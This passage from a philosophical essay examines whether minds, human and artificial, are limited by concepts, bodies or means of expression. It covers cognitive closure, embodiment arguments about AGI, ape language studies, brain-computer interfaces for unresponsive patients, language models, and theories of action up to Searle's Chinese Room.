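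If finite strings can express only a small part of what is possible, digital computers share that limit, because everything they read, store and print is a finite string. Wolpert hopes that our artificial successors will be able to conceive of more than we can. He suggests asking them what we are missing, but his own argument implies that they might have trouble putting the answer into words.

Wolpert also considers whether his essay undermines itself, since it too is a finite string, and the truths that strings leave out might include one that refutes it. He replies that mathematicians still trust their theorems, even though Gödel showed that a consistent system of rules that covers enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The mere possibility that an argument is wrong is not a reason to reject it. That seems fair, but by the same reasoning, the mere possibility of inconceivable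 truths isn't much reason to believe in them.

### Cognitive closure

Philosophers called this condition cognitive closure before Wolpert wrote about it. In 1989 Colin McGinn described a mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat can't, and a person may be able to grasp things that a monkey can't.

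McGinn thinks that the brain produces consciousness in a perfectly natural way that humans will never understand. People learn about their own experiences through introspection and about brain tissue through their senses, and neither method shows them both. Scientists can infer things they don't observe, but McGinn argues that inferences from observations of the brain will only ever lead to more physical concepts.

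The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar line in the 1970s between problems, which humans have some hope of solving, and mysteries, which they don't. One of his examples is a maze that is solved by turning at every prime-numbered junction. Rats learn many mazes but will never learn that one. Chomsky reasons from the way children pick up their first language from limited evidence. He thinks this is possible only because they are born ready to consider certain kinds of grammar and not others. The same readiness should make some other languages impossible to learn in the ordinary way. He expects scientific thinking to be similar, and whatever helps people find some good theories must also keep them from finding others.

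This is like the no free lunch theorem, which implies that a learner's assumptions help it on some problems and hurt it on others. But unhelpful assumptions may only slow learning down. Children don't pick up programming languages by overhearing them, but adults learn them from manuals. A person in the prime-number maze doesn't need an instinct for primes, because she can count the junctions and look the numbers up in a table.

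*The end of science?* (2020) bases its reply to McGinn and other pessimists on aids of this kind. It distinguishes two abilities that people might lack. Representational access is the ability to develop an accurate scientific account of something, and imaginative understanding is the ability to grasp that account immediately and intuitively.

People can know things about objects they can't imagine. Hardly anyone can picture a four-dimensional cube, for example, but it is easy to work out how many corners and edges it has. Labelling the corners of a square takes two digits, each 0 or 1 (00, 01, 10 and 11). An ordinary cube takes three digits. A four-dimensional cube takes four, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners. An edge joins two corners whose labels differ in exactly one digit, so four edges meet at each corner. Since every edge has two ends, there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges.

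The paper also points out that people can combine their tools in endlessly many ways, and argues that the pessimists must therefore show, for each supposed mystery, that no possible combination would bring us closer to a solution.

That is a demanding requirement, since nobody could check every combination. An infinite set of tools may also lack the right one, just as the infinite set of even numbers contains no odd ones. Still, the distinction weakens any argument from "we can't imagine how this could be true" to "we will never have a correct theory of it". It is less effective against Wolpert's concern that some things may have no accurate representation in any form that people use.

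### Could another mind be wholly untranslatable?

Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we can't make sense of a completely alien way of thinking. He asks what "true" could mean if some beings said mostly true things in a language that was impossible to translate into ours. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and we have to translate the sentence to say this. He thinks we can't understand truth in a language apart from connections like this one. So if translation were impossible, we would have no grounds for calling the beings' sentences true, or for thinking that they were speaking a language at all.

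Davidson is also sceptical about milder cases. To begin translating, we have to assume that the speakers are right about most ordinary things, such as whether it is raining. Any differences then show up against a large background of agreement. He argues that when we find a difference, we have no clear way to tell whether the speakers have a different concept or the same concept and a different opinion.

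Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds, so they could never understand the theory of relativity. If one of them took up philosophy and reasoned as Davidson does, he might conclude that it makes no sense to talk of truths they could never understand. He would be wrong, and Nagel sees no reason why ordinary adults could not be in the same position relative to some higher kind of mind.

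Nagel's example doesn't quite address Davidson's main case, because nine-year-olds and adults can talk to each other about snow, rain and much else. It shows that two minds can share a large part of their language while one has ideas the other will never have. People who think human minds cover a small part of what is possible don't need to claim more than that. A machine might discuss the weather with us normally and still have concepts we could not learn.

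There could also be signs of thought that don't depend on translation. Suppose a machine printed pages of symbols that nobody could read, and then correctly predicted the date and place of every large earthquake for the next ten years. People would have good reason to think the symbols meant something. Davidson might say that the predictions would give translators a place to start. Perhaps they would, but the translators still might not get very far.

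### Larger brains

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Stephen Wolfram considers what extra concepts a mind might have if its brain had 100 trillion neurons instead of the 100 billion or so that humans have. Human languages each have perhaps 30,000 common words, and he suggests that a larger brain might manage millions. Its language would probably have simpler grammar, since a single word could replace a whole phrase. Technical jargon already works like this, and is quick to use but takes a long time to learn.

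A larger working memory would also help with complicated sentences. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped" is grammatical, but most people have to stop and work out who did what. A mind that could keep track of more unfinished phrases at once would find it as easy as "the mouse escaped".

Wolfram's reasoning rests on computational irreducibility, his term for the idea that, for many processes, the only general way to find out what will happen is to go through every step. But there are always some shortcuts, such as replacing 999,999 additions with a multiplication and a division. He thinks that brains survive by finding such shortcuts, and that concepts are a way of storing them. A larger brain could hold more concepts. Artificial neural networks already sort their inputs into what may be millions of groups, most of which have no name in any human language. Wolfram leaves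 open whether these groups would be useful as concepts outside the network.

He doesn't expect larger brains to be different in every way. No finite brain could find a shortcut for everything. And in his experience, once someone understands a very abstract idea, it mostly turns out to need the same patterns of reasoning as simpler ones. If that holds in general, a larger mind would have many more concepts than we do, but we could probably learn most of them one at a time. His experience is weak evidence, though, because he can only report on abstractions that a human brain has managed to understand.

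Wolfram also thinks that brain size affects what a brain can control. A larger brain might be able to handle many more moving parts at once. He says people learnt to fly helicopters but never managed quadcopters, which have four rotors, until computers took over most of the flying. This is slightly too strong, since the French engineer Étienne Oehmichen flew a machine with four lifting rotors around a one-kilometre course in 1924.

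Which concepts are useful also depends on the senses. People rely heavily on sight, and light travels in straight lines, so they naturally describe the world in terms of shapes and positions. An animal that relied mainly on smell would need concepts for how odours drift and mix, and might have little use for geometry.

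## The view that a mind is limited by its body

Supporters of embodiment believe a limited body restricts what a mind can think as well as what it can express, because a creature with different limbs and senses would notice, want and learn different things.

*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) bases this view on what it is to be alive. Engineers understand a machine well enough to build and finish it, but a living body is never finished, because it must keep renewing the boundary between itself and its surroundings to stay alive. Food, warmth and danger therefore matter to it, while nothing matters to a pocket calculator. The work concludes that no algorithm can fully capture human intelligence. But a wasp can die too, so having something at stake is not enough for human intelligence, even if it is necessary.

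A milder claim, that a mind has to act to learn, is easier to test. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten walked around the drum in a harness. Bars connected the harness to a small gondola, which carried the other kitten through the same turns, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then let each kitten step down from a bridge, with a shallow drop on one side and what looked like a deep one on the other. The walkers always chose the shallow side, while the passengers stepped off on either. Two days of running about in a lit room were enough for the passengers to recover.

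### A human brain in an octopus's body

In November 2017 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, published the essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued against the idea that a machine slightly more intelligent than people could design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines were far more intelligent than people. Chollet thinks this idea treats intelligence as something a brain could have on its own. In his view, a person's body, senses, surroundings and culture are all parts of the mind.

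Chollet asks what would happen if someone put a newborn human brain into the body of an octopus and left it at the bottom of the sea. He doubts that it would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days. A human brain comes with built-in expectations of hands that can grab, a mouth that can suck and eyes that sit on a moving head. When the head turns left, for example, a reflex turns the eyes right and keeps the view steady. Chollet thinks a brain needs expectations like these before it can begin to control a body. He concludes that human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus.

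Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The reply compares two rules for predicting a coin toss. The first gives heads a 73 per cent chance regardless of earlier tosses. The second starts from an imaginary record of 72 heads and 26 tails, which also gives 73 per cent, and adds each new toss to that record. If the coin lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the second rule's estimate falls to about 13 per cent after 1,000 tosses. The part of the brain that controls movement could be like either rule, and Yudkowsky says that only evidence can settle which.

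He also doubts that it matters much. Nobody's ancestors woke up in a random body, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could handle it. Adults also have other ways to learn. They drive cars and fly aeroplanes, and he expects that they could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, or write software to steer it.

Later experiments suggest that both brains and machines can adapt to some unfamiliar bodies. Dani Clode and colleagues (2024) gave 596 people, aged 3 to 96, a robotic extra thumb that straps to the hand and is controlled by pressing with the toes. Within a minute, 98 per cent of them could move objects with it, though an extra thumb is a far smaller change than eight boneless arms. In simulation, Agrim Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained a single neural network to control 100 robot bodies of different shapes. It then learned to control new bodies faster than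 an untrained network did.

Chollet's newborn has no console and no adult skills, so it might well die, as he expects. Its death would show that a brain can be badly suited to its body, but not that a suitable body limits how intelligent a mind can be. The designers of a machine can also choose its body, or give it several.

### Openness to the world

According to DRZE's *Man as a deficient being*, the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976) held that humans have few instincts and no highly specialised organs, and make up for this with a unique "openness". In his view, they adapt the environment to their needs instead of adapting themselves to one environment.

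The philosopher Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, use this idea to argue that machines will never have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning intelligence as broad as a human's. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they say that an animal's instincts act as a filter, letting through only the stimuli that set off one of its built-in behaviours. A tick waiting on a blade of grass, for instance, responds to the smell and warmth of a passing mammal and to very little else. People, they say, have no such filter and can take an interest in anything.

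Landgrebe and Smith regard speech as a bodily skill, much like grasping a cup. Speakers hear their own voices, watch their listeners' faces, and adjust both their words and their aims. They learned the word "bitter" by tasting bitter things while other people used the word. Everything they say also draws on a personal history, which machines don't have.

From this they infer that no machine will ever converse as people do. What someone says next depends on far more than the previous remark, and they hold that no known kind of mathematics can model such a process. Conversations also vary so much that no collection of examples could be large enough to train a machine, and people leave much of what they mean unsaid. Since they count conversation as a requirement for AGI, they conclude that AGI is impossible.

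This was a more natural conclusion in 2019, when the best-known talking machines were Siri and Alexa. Language models can now hold long conversations on almost any subject, in speech and in writing, although they have no sense of taste. Landgrebe and Smith set a strict test, in which the machine must also see the other person, and the person must never have to make allowances for it. It is still debatable whether any machine passes, but a shortage of examples has been a much smaller obstacle than Landgrebe and Smith expected.

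Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, now base their argument on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average of the two is 1.05, so the total money held by a large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake. After 100 rounds, players who started with £100 have an average of £13,150 each, because a few have won enormous sums, while the typical player has about 52 pence.

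Machine learning relies on averages too. Training adjusts a model until its average error on past examples is low. The mathematical guarantee that it will also do well on new examples assumes that they come from the same source, with the same things turning up as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this never holds in an open environment, because people and nature keep producing new kinds of situations. They define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to such situations without any preparation, which the human brain can do.

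They call themselves strict materialists and don't appeal to a soul. They argue that nobody could ever obtain the equations and starting conditions needed to compute the workings of a brain, which has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They don't claim that the computation would be impossible for someone who had them.

The weak step in the argument is the inference that a system with no guarantee of success will fail. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds has no guarantee of managing in Naples, but most people do manage. The gamble itself isn't ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic are enough to see that a sensible person should refuse to play. Landgrebe and Smith say the example is too simple to generalise to real complex systems. They also predict that machines "will not be able to cope" with sequences of words missing from their training material. Most long sentences that people type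 to a chatbot have never occurred before, and chatbots cope with nearly all of them. AI systems have also proved theorems that nobody had proved before.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023), a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, gives the fullest reply to their earlier book on the subject. He distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model systems like the brain from the stronger claim that no mathematics ever could. The book asserts the stronger claim, but he thinks it gives evidence only for the weaker one. A real impossibility proof would derive a contradiction, as the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable does.

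Rapaport also asks why a machine would need such a complete model. A self-driving car that causes some serious accidents is still worth having if it causes fewer than human drivers do. A balloonist can fly without tracking the atoms in the balloon. His remarks on partial models also bear on openness, though he doesn't discuss it by name. No animal can sense everything, and one that tried would be overwhelmed by irrelevant detail, so people must filter the world too. If people can act sensibly with an incomplete picture, he sees no reason why a machine could not.

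Landgrebe and Smith deny ever asking for perfection. They say that nobody can model even a parrot that solves a new problem at the first attempt while looking for food. That may be true, but engineers don't always need to understand how an animal does something to build a machine that does it. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as saying that people can fly although they still don't understand feathers.

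### Having enough responses

A body could also limit a mind by giving it too few responses. W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, expressed this idea in the mid-twentieth century as the law of requisite variety: a controller needs at least as many distinct states as the system it controls. A doctor who may meet six diseases, each cured by a different medicine, needs all six medicines. If she has only three, she cannot cure the other three diseases, however clever she is.

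Nikolić (2015), in *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence*, applies the law to the brain. He uses an estimate that each synapse can store 4.6 bits, so it has about 24 distinguishable settings. He multiplies 24 by the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses to get about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ states, which he treats as the largest number of situations a brain could tell apart without learning anything new.

He then counts sentences. An educated English speaker might know 8,250 nouns, 3,000 verbs and 3,000 adjectives. These words can form about 2 × 10¹¹ noun-verb-noun sentences, which is well within the limit. Adding an adjective to each noun brings the total to about 2 × 10¹⁸, nearly a thousand times the limit. If the limit held, most pairs of these five-word sentences would sound the same to us, but they don't.

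Nikolić explains this by arguing that the brain has three levels of organisation, while an ordinary AI system has two, one that learns and one that acts. In his account, slow learning, which he traces to the genes, builds up a store of concepts. This store can readjust the network of neurons in under a second to suit what the person sees or hears. If the store has 10¹² states and the adjustable part of the network has 10¹⁰, together they have 10²² possible combinations. He concludes that no two-level AI of a reasonable size could match a human.

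The argument depends on mistakenly adding the settings of synapses instead of multiplying them. Two synapses with 24 settings each have 24 × 24 = 576 joint settings, not 48. For 10¹⁴ synapses, the number is 24 raised to the power 10¹⁴, which has about 138 trillion digits. Fourteen synapses have enough joint settings to give each of those five-word sentences its own state. Nikolić multiplies correctly when he combines his two levels, and the same rule applies to synapses.

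His numbers would matter for a brain that stored a separate reply to every sentence, like Block's conversation machine, because 2 × 10¹⁸ replies would not fit into 4.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. But someone who knows the words and the grammar doesn't need to store a separate reply to "hungry dogs chase small cats".

Ashby's law applies to bodies as well as brains, but it is easier to satisfy than it looks because a response can be a sequence of actions. A person with one working finger and ten keys can make ten different responses with one key press and a million with six. Even at 10 bits per second, one estimate of how fast people's behaviour conveys information, ten seconds of behaviour could take about 10³⁰ different forms. A human body therefore runs short of responses mainly when it has to act quickly.

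### Bennett's upper bound

Bennett (2023) argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that software cannot be judged on its own, because what a program does depends on the machine that runs it. The same line of code might raise one robot's arm and lower another's, so it makes no sense to call the code intelligent without saying which robot it is for. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, has this problem too, because the score depends on which universal Turing machine one uses to measure simplicity. Bennett compares the idea of intelligent software in a separate body to Descartes's belief that mind and body are different substances.

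Bennett therefore treats the mind as part of its environment, which has a set of possible states. A "declarative program" is anything that is true in some states and false in others, such as "the door is open". An embodied system can register or bring about only a finite selection of these programs, which Bennett calls its vocabulary. A statement is a set of programs from the vocabulary that can all be true together. Its extension is the set of all statements that include it, so a vague statement has a larger extension than a detailed one.

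A task consists of inputs and the outputs that count as correct for them. A policy is a statement that narrows down which outputs to choose, and it is correct if it leaves exactly the correct ones. Several policies may be correct for the same task. Bennett proves in earlier work that the correct policy with the largest extension, which he calls the weakest, is the most likely to also work on a wider task.

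For example, suppose a robot learns to fetch cups in a kitchen where every cup is red. "Fetch a cup" and "fetch a red cup" both give the right result there. In a house that also has blue, green and white cups, only the weaker policy, "fetch a cup", still works. If we count an output as just a kind of object and a colour, "fetch a cup" covers four outputs and "fetch a red cup" covers one.

Bennett defines the utility of a vocabulary for a task γ as

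ε(γ) = max (|E_π| − |O_γ|)

where |E_π| is the size of the extension of a correct policy π, |O_γ| is the number of correct outputs, and the maximum is over all the correct policies. In the first kitchen there is one correct output, a red cup, so the utility is 4 − 1 = 3. If the robot's only sensor were a detector for red cups, its vocabulary would have no item for cups in general. The utility would be 0, and no amount of clever programming would let it generalise to blue ones.

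The upper bound on intelligence comes from choosing the vocabulary with the highest utility for the task, then the weakest correct policy in that vocabulary. No other combination is more likely to generalise. Utility is highest when the vocabulary contains every declarative program, but anything people can build has a finite vocabulary, and a very large one might make the task impractical to compute. Bennett concludes that AGI will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed.

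This account clearly explains how a body can hold a mind back, since the robot with the poor sensor fails because of its hardware. It is much less informative as a bound on machines, because the bound applies equally to people and doesn't show how close either comes to it. A machine could be far more intelligent than people and still be well below the bound. The proof also treats all tasks as equally likely, on the grounds that an environment doesn't favour any goal. But some tasks come up far more often than others in real environments, and a system that expects the common ones could do better than the weakest policy.

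### Apes, speech and signs

If a body limits only what a mind can express, giving the mind a new way to express itself should reveal thoughts that were already there. Psychologists have tried this with chimpanzees. Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home from soon after her birth in 1947, and treated her much like a child. She copied them readily. In a passage in *Transition to language*, the Hayeses describe her dusting, washing dishes, sharpening pencils, sawing and hammering, but add that she was silent where a child would have chattered all day. After years of training, in which the Hayeses shaped her lips with their hands, she could say "mama", "papa", "cup" and perhaps "up".

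Allen and Beatrix Gardner tried signs instead. In 1966 they began raising Washoe, who was about ten months old, among people who used American Sign Language around her. They counted a sign as learned only after three observers had each seen her use it appropriately without prompting, and she had then used it on fifteen days in a row. After 51 months she had learned 132 signs. The Gardners later raised several more chimpanzees in the same way. *A Longitudinal Assessment of Vocabulary Retention in Symbol-Competent Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* reports that these chimpanzees used signs much as children do, including in two-way exchanges. Viki learned only four spoken words, and although she and Washoe may have differed as individuals and had different teachers, the gap is large, and chimpanzees can evidently learn far more symbols than they can pronounce.

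Macaques' throats may not be what stops them from speaking. Tecumseh Fitch and colleagues (2016) took X-ray films of macaques as they called, ate and made faces. They traced 99 shapes of the vocal tract and calculated the sound that each would produce. The monkeys could have made five distinct vowels, roughly those in "bit", "bet", "bat", "but" and "bought". The researchers also synthesised a macaque voice saying "Will you marry me?", which was easy to understand. They concluded that macaques don't speak because their brains lack the necessary control.

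Researchers still disagree about how much speech depends on anatomy. *Sequence and hierarchy in vocal rhythms and phonology* calls the low position of the human larynx a red herring in explaining why other primates don't learn complex sounds. *Evolution of the human tongue and emergence of speech biomechanics* maintains that various human speech sounds need a human tongue. Both could be right, since a language can do without some of these sounds, and a speaker with five vowels and a few consonants could still say a great deal.

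Chimpanzees may also have some control over their voices. Ekström, Gannon and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzee utterances refute purported missing links for novel vocalizations and syllabic speech*, studied old recordings of two chimpanzees, Johnny and Renata, who seemed to say "mama". They mixed one clip of each with recordings of people with Parkinson's disease and told 61 listeners that all the speakers were human. Among answers that fit a two-syllable pattern, about three quarters of the consonants listeners wrote down for the chimpanzees were "m". Wild chimpanzees have no call like "mama", so Ekström and colleagues think Johnny and Renata must have learned it. But the evidence is one word from two animals, and nobody knows how either was trained.

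Teaching apes to sign did not reveal a hidden capacity for language. Herbert Terrace and colleagues taught about 125 signs to another chimpanzee, Nim, and in 1979 they reported on more than 19,000 of his combinations. The average length of these combinations stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs for more than a year and a half, whereas children's sentences grow steadily longer as their vocabulary grows. Film showed that many of Nim's signs repeated what his teacher had just signed. The Gardners objected to the way Nim was taught, but no signing ape has told long stories or argued about the past.

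Supporters of embodiment can say that the gap between what apes think and what they can express was therefore fairly small. That seems right, but it doesn't support the claim that bodies limit minds. Washoe's hands could make the signs of a complete human language, so if she never acquired that language, the reason is more likely to be her brain than her hands.

### Patients who cannot respond

Some people have thoughts they cannot express. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman who had shown no sign of awareness in the five months since a car accident. They put her in a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through the rooms of her house. Different areas of her brain became active for the two tasks, and the patterns matched those of twelve healthy volunteers, so she was following the instructions even though she did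 not move.

Martin Monti and colleagues (2010) adapted the method so that a patient could answer questions. Of 54 patients with severe disorders of consciousness, five could change their brain activity on request. The researchers asked one of them six yes-or-no questions about his family, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. They told him to imagine playing tennis for yes and walking through familiar places for no. He answered five correctly, and the scanner detected no response to the sixth.

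The largest study so far, by Yelena Bodien and colleagues (2024), combined results from six hospitals. Among 241 patients who made no visible response to commands, 60, or a quarter, showed brain activity indicating that they were following the commands. The same tests detected such activity in only 38 per cent of 112 patients who could visibly follow commands. The tests evidently miss many people who can understand, so the true share among patients with no visible response could be well above a quarter.

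Implants can restore much of what such people have lost, at least for those whose brains still plan speech. Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) placed 256 electrodes in the brain of a 45-year-old man whose speech had become almost unintelligible because of motor neurone disease. When he tried to talk, software matched the activity of his neurons to the sounds of English, and a language model then predicted the most likely words. On the first day, the system got 99.6 per cent of words right with a vocabulary of 50. Later it reached 97.5 per cent with a vocabulary of 125,000, and he used it to converse at about 32 words a minute.

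In 2025 Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues gave the same man a synthetic voice that sounded almost as soon as he tried to speak. He could change its tone to ask a question and use it to sing short tunes. Listeners understood about 60 per cent of the words, compared with 4 per cent when he spoke unaided. Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025) tested four people who only imagined speaking, without trying to move their mouths, and decoded as many as 74 per cent of the words correctly.

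So a person can lose nearly all output and keep a working mind, which is consistent with defining intelligence as an inner process. Supporters of embodiment can fairly reply that all these people formed their minds while their bodies worked. The tennis test even depends on this, since a patient has to know what it is like to swing an arm. Most of the speech implants likewise read the brain's signals to a tongue and jaw that the person can no longer control.

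A better test would be someone whose body had never worked normally. People with spinal muscular atrophy come close, because the disease weakens their muscles from early life and many of the children who have it never walk. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues (2002) compared 96 affected children and teenagers with 45 of their healthy siblings and 59 other healthy children. The average IQ was about 110 in the affected group, 107 among the siblings and 104 among the other children. Exploring the world on foot is evidently not necessary for ordinary human intelligence. But the affected children could see, hear and talk, and other people could bring things to them, so the study doesn't show whether a mind could develop without a body.

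### Minds that learned mostly from text

Language models are the nearest thing to a mind without a body. They learned mostly from text, and the earlier ones learned only from text. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) gave thousands of place names to Llama 2, a model trained only on text, and could work out from its internal activity roughly where each place lies on a map. The model could have learned this from text because people write about which towns are near each other. The finding contradicts a strong version of the embodied view, which implies that the model should have learned the patterns of language but nothing about the world it describes.

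Defenders of the embodied view can reasonably answer that the people who wrote the model's training text had bodies, and that the model relies on what they learned by having them. But they then concede much of their claim, because if a machine can get what it needs from people's experience, it doesn't need a body of its own, at least for the parts of that experience that people have written down.

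What people haven't written down may be harder for AI models to learn. People rarely describe what anyone can see at a glance, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of each question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

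This fits the idea that sight is hard to learn from text. But Kelly and colleagues built their exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it concentrates on the models' weak spots. The 73 per cent is also a share of the mistakes, and the best models made few. If that share held for a model that missed 4 per cent of the 544 questions, about 16 of its mistakes would be failures of perception. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point about blind spots applies here too, and they add that a high score on one kind of task doesn't show broad ability either.

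Seeing is also only one part of having a body. A model could get better at seeing by training on more pictures and video, without ever moving or having anything at stake. A woman paralysed from the neck down since birth could probably answer nearly all of the exam's questions if she could see the screen and tell someone what to write.

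## What counts as a person's own output

If the paralysed woman dictates exam answers to a helper, the answers are hers and not the helper's, even though the helper wrote every word. Before we can say how large the human repertoire is, we have to decide which of the things people bring about count as their own output.

### One movement, many deeds

The philosopher Arthur Danto introduced the term "basic action" in the 1960s. He contrasted basic actions, which a person does directly, with nonbasic ones, which a person does by doing something else. *How to Perform a Nonbasic Action* (Kelley, 2022) gives the example of voting by raising an arm. Danto at first thought that the basic action causes the nonbasic one, so raising the arm would cause a separate act of voting.

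Donald Davidson rejected this picture in his essay "Agency" (1971). A man moves his finger, which flips a switch, lights up a room and alerts a burglar. Davidson says the man performed one action, moving his finger, which we can also describe by any of its effects. To argue for this, he uses the example of a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, so killing the king can't be a further action of hers. Davidson concludes that "we never do more than move our bodies" and that the rest is up to nature.

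Oddly, this means the queen has finished killing the king before he dies. But the same reasoning works well for some modern cases. If a programmer starts a long calculation and dies that night, she has already done her part in producing whatever it prints a year later.

Davidson also needs a way to tell actions from accidents. He imagines a naval officer who presses a button to call for tea, but the button fires a torpedo and sinks the battleship Bismarck. Sinking the ship counts as the officer's action because he pressed the button on purpose. It would not count as his action if a wave had thrown him against the button. People can therefore do things they never intended, as long as they meant to do something by moving as they did.

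Davidson holds that the man at the switch performed one action, which has several descriptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Alvin Goldman counted several actions, each of which generates the next. Hornsby (1999), in *Anomalousness in Action*, keeps Davidson's single action but distinguishes it from the things the man did. His moving of his finger at nine o'clock happened once and belongs to him alone, whereas flipping a switch is something he can do again and other people can do too. A repertoire has to consist of repeatable things like these, because a list of one-off events would only record what someone did on particular occasions.

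The size of the repertoire depends on which repeatable things we include. If we include only basic movements, it is fairly small and has changed little in thousands of years. If we include everything people can do with those movements, it has no fixed size and grows whenever the surroundings change. In 1800 anyone could push a finger upwards, but nobody could light a room that way. Electric wiring later made this possible, though people's bodies had not changed.

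Some deeds involve no movement. In *Agency and Actions*, Hornsby (2004) gives the example of a performer who takes revenge on a producer by not turning up, which spoils the show. The audience can see that she isn't there, so her absence is an output in the broad sense.

The philosopher Michael Thompson apparently doubts that any action is basic. To raise an arm, a person has to raise it halfway, and before that a quarter of the way, and so on. If each part were a separate action, raising an arm would involve infinitely many. Hornsby, in *Basic Activity*, replies that nobody could do anything if everything had to be done by doing something else. She compares an action to a film of a man buttering toast. We can stop the film at any frame, but that doesn't mean he was intentionally doing a different thing in each stretch.

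### Trying, skiing and hammering

In *Action and Trying*, McGinn argues that Davidson should have located action further inwards, in trying rather than in moving the body. When a physiotherapist asks a paralysed patient to move his arm, the patient may try and fail, just as someone may fail to lift a weight that is too heavy. McGinn therefore suggests that trying is all we directly do, and that the body belongs with the rest of nature. A footballer who tries to score is thinking about the goal, not about her leg.

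If trying is the only thing a person directly does, a speech implant plays the same role as a mouth. A man tries to say a word, and either his tongue or a computer produces the sound. But other people normally can't observe trying, so on this view what a person directly does isn't output at all.

Hornsby finds a similar move inwards in David Hume, who learned from anatomy that the will acts first on nerves and muscles. Hume concluded that we have no power to move our limbs, which is plainly false. McGinn can avoid that conclusion by saying that we move our limbs by trying to. But something has to control the muscles in detail while the footballer thinks about the goal, so McGinn ends by qualifying his proposal to say that a human action combines the person's trying with the brain's control of movement.

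Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe, author of *Intention* (1957), object to Davidson from the other direction. Leiter Reports' *Two different pictures of how we are related to the world* quotes Frederick Stoutland's version of their view. He says skiing is a bodily activity that extends beyond the body, as hammering and writing are, rather than a matter of moving one's legs and thereby causing skis to move. Nobody can walk without a surface to walk on, so the surroundings are part of walking.

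Readers of the post doubted that this was much of a disagreement. One said that Davidson could call skiing a movement that people can make only on skis. Another imagined a man on luminous skis on a moonless night. If an onlooker asked what was making the glowing things move, "a man's legs" would be a good answer, and the reader saw no sign that Anscombe would have rejected it. Another reader replied that Stoutland had said only that skiing isn't primarily a matter of causing movements. The dispute still affects what belongs in a repertoire, because a list of leg movements leaves out skiing if skiing is a bodily activity in its own right.

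### The copied proof

Suppose a mathematician dictates to an eight-year-old a short proof that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. Any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, or 2(a + b + 1), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. The child writes the proof down correctly without understanding any of it.

The child has written the same string the mathematician would have written, and in doing so she has written out a proof, even if she doesn't know what a proof is. Dawn, one of Hornsby's runners, is in a similar position. She decides to run until she is out of breath, and by chance that happens after a mile, so she has run a mile without setting out to.

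Whether the child has proved anything depends on what "prove" means. Kelley points out that some verbs may mean only that someone caused a certain result. "Raise one's arm" could be one of these, in which case a woman who lifts her paralysed arm by pressing a button has raised it. Other verbs, such as "judge" and "decide", mean more than that. The child has proved the theorem if proving it means getting a correct proof onto paper, but not if it means establishing the theorem by seeing why each line follows.

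A mistake would show the difference. If the mathematician accidentally said "2(a + b) + 1", she would probably notice that this number is odd and correct herself, while the child would just write it down. Some philosophers use a similar test to tell actions from accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. He wanted the man to fall and made him fall, but not intentionally. One explanation is that he was not guiding his hands, and would not have adjusted them if the rope had been stickier. The child passes this test for handwriting, since she would press harder if the pencil became faint, but she fails it for mathematics, since she would not correct the mathematician's mistake.

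Megill and Melvin's sets of strings can't distinguish a child's copy of a proof from the mathematician's, because the two are the same string. The copy is good evidence that the proof is within human range, but no evidence that the child could have found it.

### The Chinese Room

A child taking dictation has someone to tell her each line. In John Searle's Chinese Room, from his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs", a set of rules replaces that person. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. When symbols come in, he uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand out, identifying them only by their shapes. People outside take the incoming symbols to be questions and find his answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle says he still wouldn't understand a word. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a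 program, he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

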